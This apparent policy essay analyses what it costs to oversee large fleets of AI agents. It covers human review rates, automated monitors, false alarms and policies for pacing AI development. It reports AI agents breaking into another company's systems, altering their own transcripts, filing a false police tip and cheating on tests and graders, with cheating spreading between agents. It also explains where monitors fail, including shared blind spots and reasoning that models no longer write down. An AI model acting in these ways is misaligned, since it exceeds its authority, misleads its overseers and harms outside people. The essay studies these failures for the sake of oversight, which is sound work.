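The reading load looks lighter when measured against the work done. In SemiAnalysis's records, a day of analyst work took about 50,000 output tokens, which a person could read in 2.6 hours, so one person could read everything that three human-equivalent workers write. But the day's work also included about 1.35 million tokens of new input, such as files and search results, which would take almost nine working days to read. A reviewer checking whether an agent understood a file correctly may have to read the file too.

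Cheaper methods need far fewer people. The table assumes a million agents that never stop writing, and the review times and frequencies are invented.

| Method | Assumption | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 100 tokens per second per agent | 57 million |
| Read summaries | A hundredth of the full length | 570,000 |
| Check finished results | One result an hour, ten minutes each | 500,000 |
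| Read a random sample | One session in 1,000 | 57,000 |
| Approve risky actions | Three a day per agent, two minutes each | 12,500 |

Even the last method would take more people than the roughly 10,000 who work at the frontier AI companies. Each method can also miss something important. For random sampling, the chance of finding a fault depends on how common it is:

**chance of reading at least one bad session = 1 − (1 − s)^n**

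Here s is the fraction of sessions that people read, and n is the number of sessions with the fault. If reviewers read one session in 1,000, they have a 95% chance of seeing a bad habit that appears in 3,000 sessions, but only a 0.1% chance of seeing a break-in that happens in one session. Sampling therefore works well for finding common faults but very poorly for rare disasters.

A summary can't be more reliable than the record it is based on. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened, mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Summaries should therefore draw on logs that agents can't edit.

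Checking only the finished result doesn't show how the agent produced it. For example, an agent could return a correct answer that it took from a system it had no permission to enter.

Approving risky actions works only if the developer knows which actions are risky. In October 2026, Fortune reported that one of Anthropic's Claude models had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Filling in a web form is an ordinary action for an agent, so a filter designed to catch hacking could easily let it through.

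### Demands on people so far

Agents also need people to help them finish their work. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If half of all day-long tasks needed one 15-minute intervention, each human-equivalent worker would take up 7.5 minutes of a person's eight-hour day on average, so one person could support 64 workers. The 7 million workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 would need about 110,000 people.

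The intervention rate measures how much agents depend on people, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Many interventions probably steer an agent back to the task, and researchers may sometimes step in when the agent would have managed alone. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Agents also save people some time. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

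Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the organisations that test models for danger are also under pressure from the pace of development and the rising cost of compute, while the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and resumed most testing around the start of October. An organisation short of oversight can slow down in this way, but a company with competitors has strong reasons not to.

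Academic review gives a rough idea of what happens when AI increases the volume of work much faster than the number of reviewers. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two. Both systems came under strain when submissions doubled, and the AI workforce could grow about 12-fold in a year on the trends discussed in the previous section.

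### What automated monitoring costs

AI models would have to do most of the reading. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews the actions of another and the reasoning that other agent writes while planning them. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor that detects something worrying can trigger an automatic safeguard or flag it for a person to review.

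The cost depends on how much the monitor checks and how expensive it is to run:

**monitoring cost as a share of inference = fraction of tokens checked × (monitor's cost per token / worker's cost per token)**

AI 2027 assumes that a monitor costing a tenth as much per token as the workers checks half of all tokens, which adds 5% to the cost of inference. On the illustrative gigawatt from the first section, this would lower the number of running instances from 3.33 million to 3.17 million. If the monitor checked every token and cost as much per token as the workers, it would double the cost of inference and halve the number of instances to 1.67 million.

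A monitor as large as the worker can use much less energy than the worker, because it mostly reads, which takes far less energy than writing. At the rates Cho and colleagues measured, another copy of the same model would use about 39 joules to read the new input and output of a programming agent's typical request once, or 10% of the energy the request takes. In a busier service, where the request might take only 150 joules, the share would be 26%. Both figures leave out the energy the monitor uses for its own reasoning and for looking back at earlier parts of the session, so 5% is probably too low for a monitor as capable as the worker.

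AI 2027 also forecasts that monitoring will rise from 2% of a leading company's total compute in 2024 to 4% at the end of 2027. The stated method is to add the shares for customers and research agents, then divide by 20. Those two uses make up only 19% of compute by late 2027, so the method would give about 1%. The forecast doesn't explain the difference, but 4% would fit if monitors also checked the company's other internal work.

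### The hopeful case

If energy per token falls by the same factor for workers and monitors, a company can run ten times as many workers and still spend only 5% of its inference budget on checking them. This is a large advantage over human monitoring, because people's reading speed doesn't improve.

There is some evidence that monitors can catch bad behaviour. In one experiment in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 attempts by agents to cheat on a programming test. OpenAI, quoted by Henry, reported that its current monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what the attack looked like, but a day would have given people plenty of time to stop the agents.

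AI workers could also improve oversight methods. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety too, and help build defences against dangerous agents. One percent of 7 million human-equivalent workers is 70,000, seven times the combined staff of the frontier companies. But these workers could do only the safety work that models are already good at, which METR's results suggest doesn't yet include designing useful tests of AI ability.

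Companies would also have to choose to spend compute this way. AI 2027 expects alignment research, which aims to make models reliably do what people intend, to get 3% of a leading company's internal workloads in 2027, or less than 2% of all its compute. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

### False alarms and shared blind spots

A monitor that is cheap to run can still leave people with many false alarms to review. Suppose a million agents complete 24 million one-hour sessions a day, and one session in 100,000, or 240 a day, contains something serious. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions would raise about 240,000 alarms a day, of which 216 would be real.

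**reviewers needed = alarms per day × minutes per alarm / 480**

At ten minutes per alarm, 5,000 people could check them all. Each would handle 48 alarms a day and see a real case about once a month, so many reviewers would probably start dismissing alarms too quickly. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, about 500 people would be enough, and about one alarm in 110 would be real. But a less sensitive monitor usually misses more real cases.

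A company could add a second monitor to catch cases the first one misses. If each misses 10% of serious cases and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same cases, in which case the second adds almost nothing. A monitor built from the same model as the workers could likewise fail to flag mistakes it would have made itself. Using another developer's model should help, though models trained on similar text may still share some faults.

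Monitors also depend on the reasoning that agents write down, which is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

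OpenAI researchers also conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), whose authors include Jakub Pachocki, bases this conclusion on two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better training on text improves the first, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect.

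This trend also affects the energy calculation, because a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning uses fewer tokens per task, so the same power supports more workers. Each worker also produces less text, which takes fewer resources to check but contains less evidence of what the model was doing. A fall in the resources needed for monitoring could therefore mean that oversight is getting worse.

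Henry proposes examining the model's internal calculations as well as its text. The tools for this are still immature. Henry quotes specialists at Google DeepMind, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long, complex tasks.

### How cheating spreads between agents

The calculations so far treat each agent separately, but agents that work together can copy one another's faults. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that used six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program or report the faulty test.

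When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each member's work and whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats helped much less than one might expect. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats. The rejected code was still there for other agents to see, and it contained a method that passed the test. Removing rejected work from the shared record, as well as marking it, would be a sensible precaution.

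Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Three rounds after the first agents saw its work, the share of agents that cheated had risen from 11% to 30%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Other results are more encouraging. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. But when the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite warnings.

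The study covers only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a real company. Real incidents suggest the effect exists, though. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behaviour seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents through a shared message board. It cautions that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. It also says there is no known evidence that any of them reported the others.

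In a case study of AI agents working on mathematical proofs, the group solved 37 problems honestly before one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The remaining 34 were then cleared in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected. According to the technology site tbreak, they checked fake proofs, warned other agents and filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating.

A fault that spreads between agents becomes easier to find by sampling as it becomes more common, but a daily or weekly sample could come long after the fault has reached most of the agents. When agents share their work, it matters more to monitor them in real time and to be able to stop a whole group at once.

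### Slowing down so that oversight can catch up

If oversight can't grow as fast as the AI workforce, the remaining option is to limit the size of the workforce or how fast it improves. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The law would also include a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the abilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a 14-day wait.

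A waiting period gives people time to test a new model before it joins the research workforce. It doesn't limit the number of agents, because the company can still run as many copies of its older models as its chips allow, so the 57 million readers in the earlier example would have just as much to read.

Critics have estimated how much delay the proposal would cause. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly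 weaker than the one being held back. Both estimates come from forecasting models by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they aren't independent.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day trial hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

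OpenAI's experience in summer 2026 shows that the effect of a limit depends on what it restricts. In July, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August, OpenAI restricted only its Astra models, and as described earlier, other models took up about 85% of the chips that this freed. The published percentages imply that total use in these workloads fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model can therefore make work with that model safer while leaving the total amount of AI work almost unchanged.

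A cap on compute would limit the amount of work more directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

Their proposal would also move compute towards oversight. In their example, a company cuts this research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Automated safeguards and other research, including safety, each rise from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share grows from 19% to 51%. The company would have nearly three times as much compute for safeguards, but also far more customer traffic to check.

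In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally combine a cap, for its immediate effect, with a waiting period, for its longer-term effect. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how to enforce it, so politicians could adopt a badly designed version.

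Enforcement would require reliable information about what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that regular disclosures checked by outside auditors are needed for nearly every limit short of switching the chips off, including limits that don't mention compute. Auditors would need records of what each agent was working on as well as chip counts, because a programming agent that works for a customer and one that improves the company's next model may run on the same chips with the same weights.
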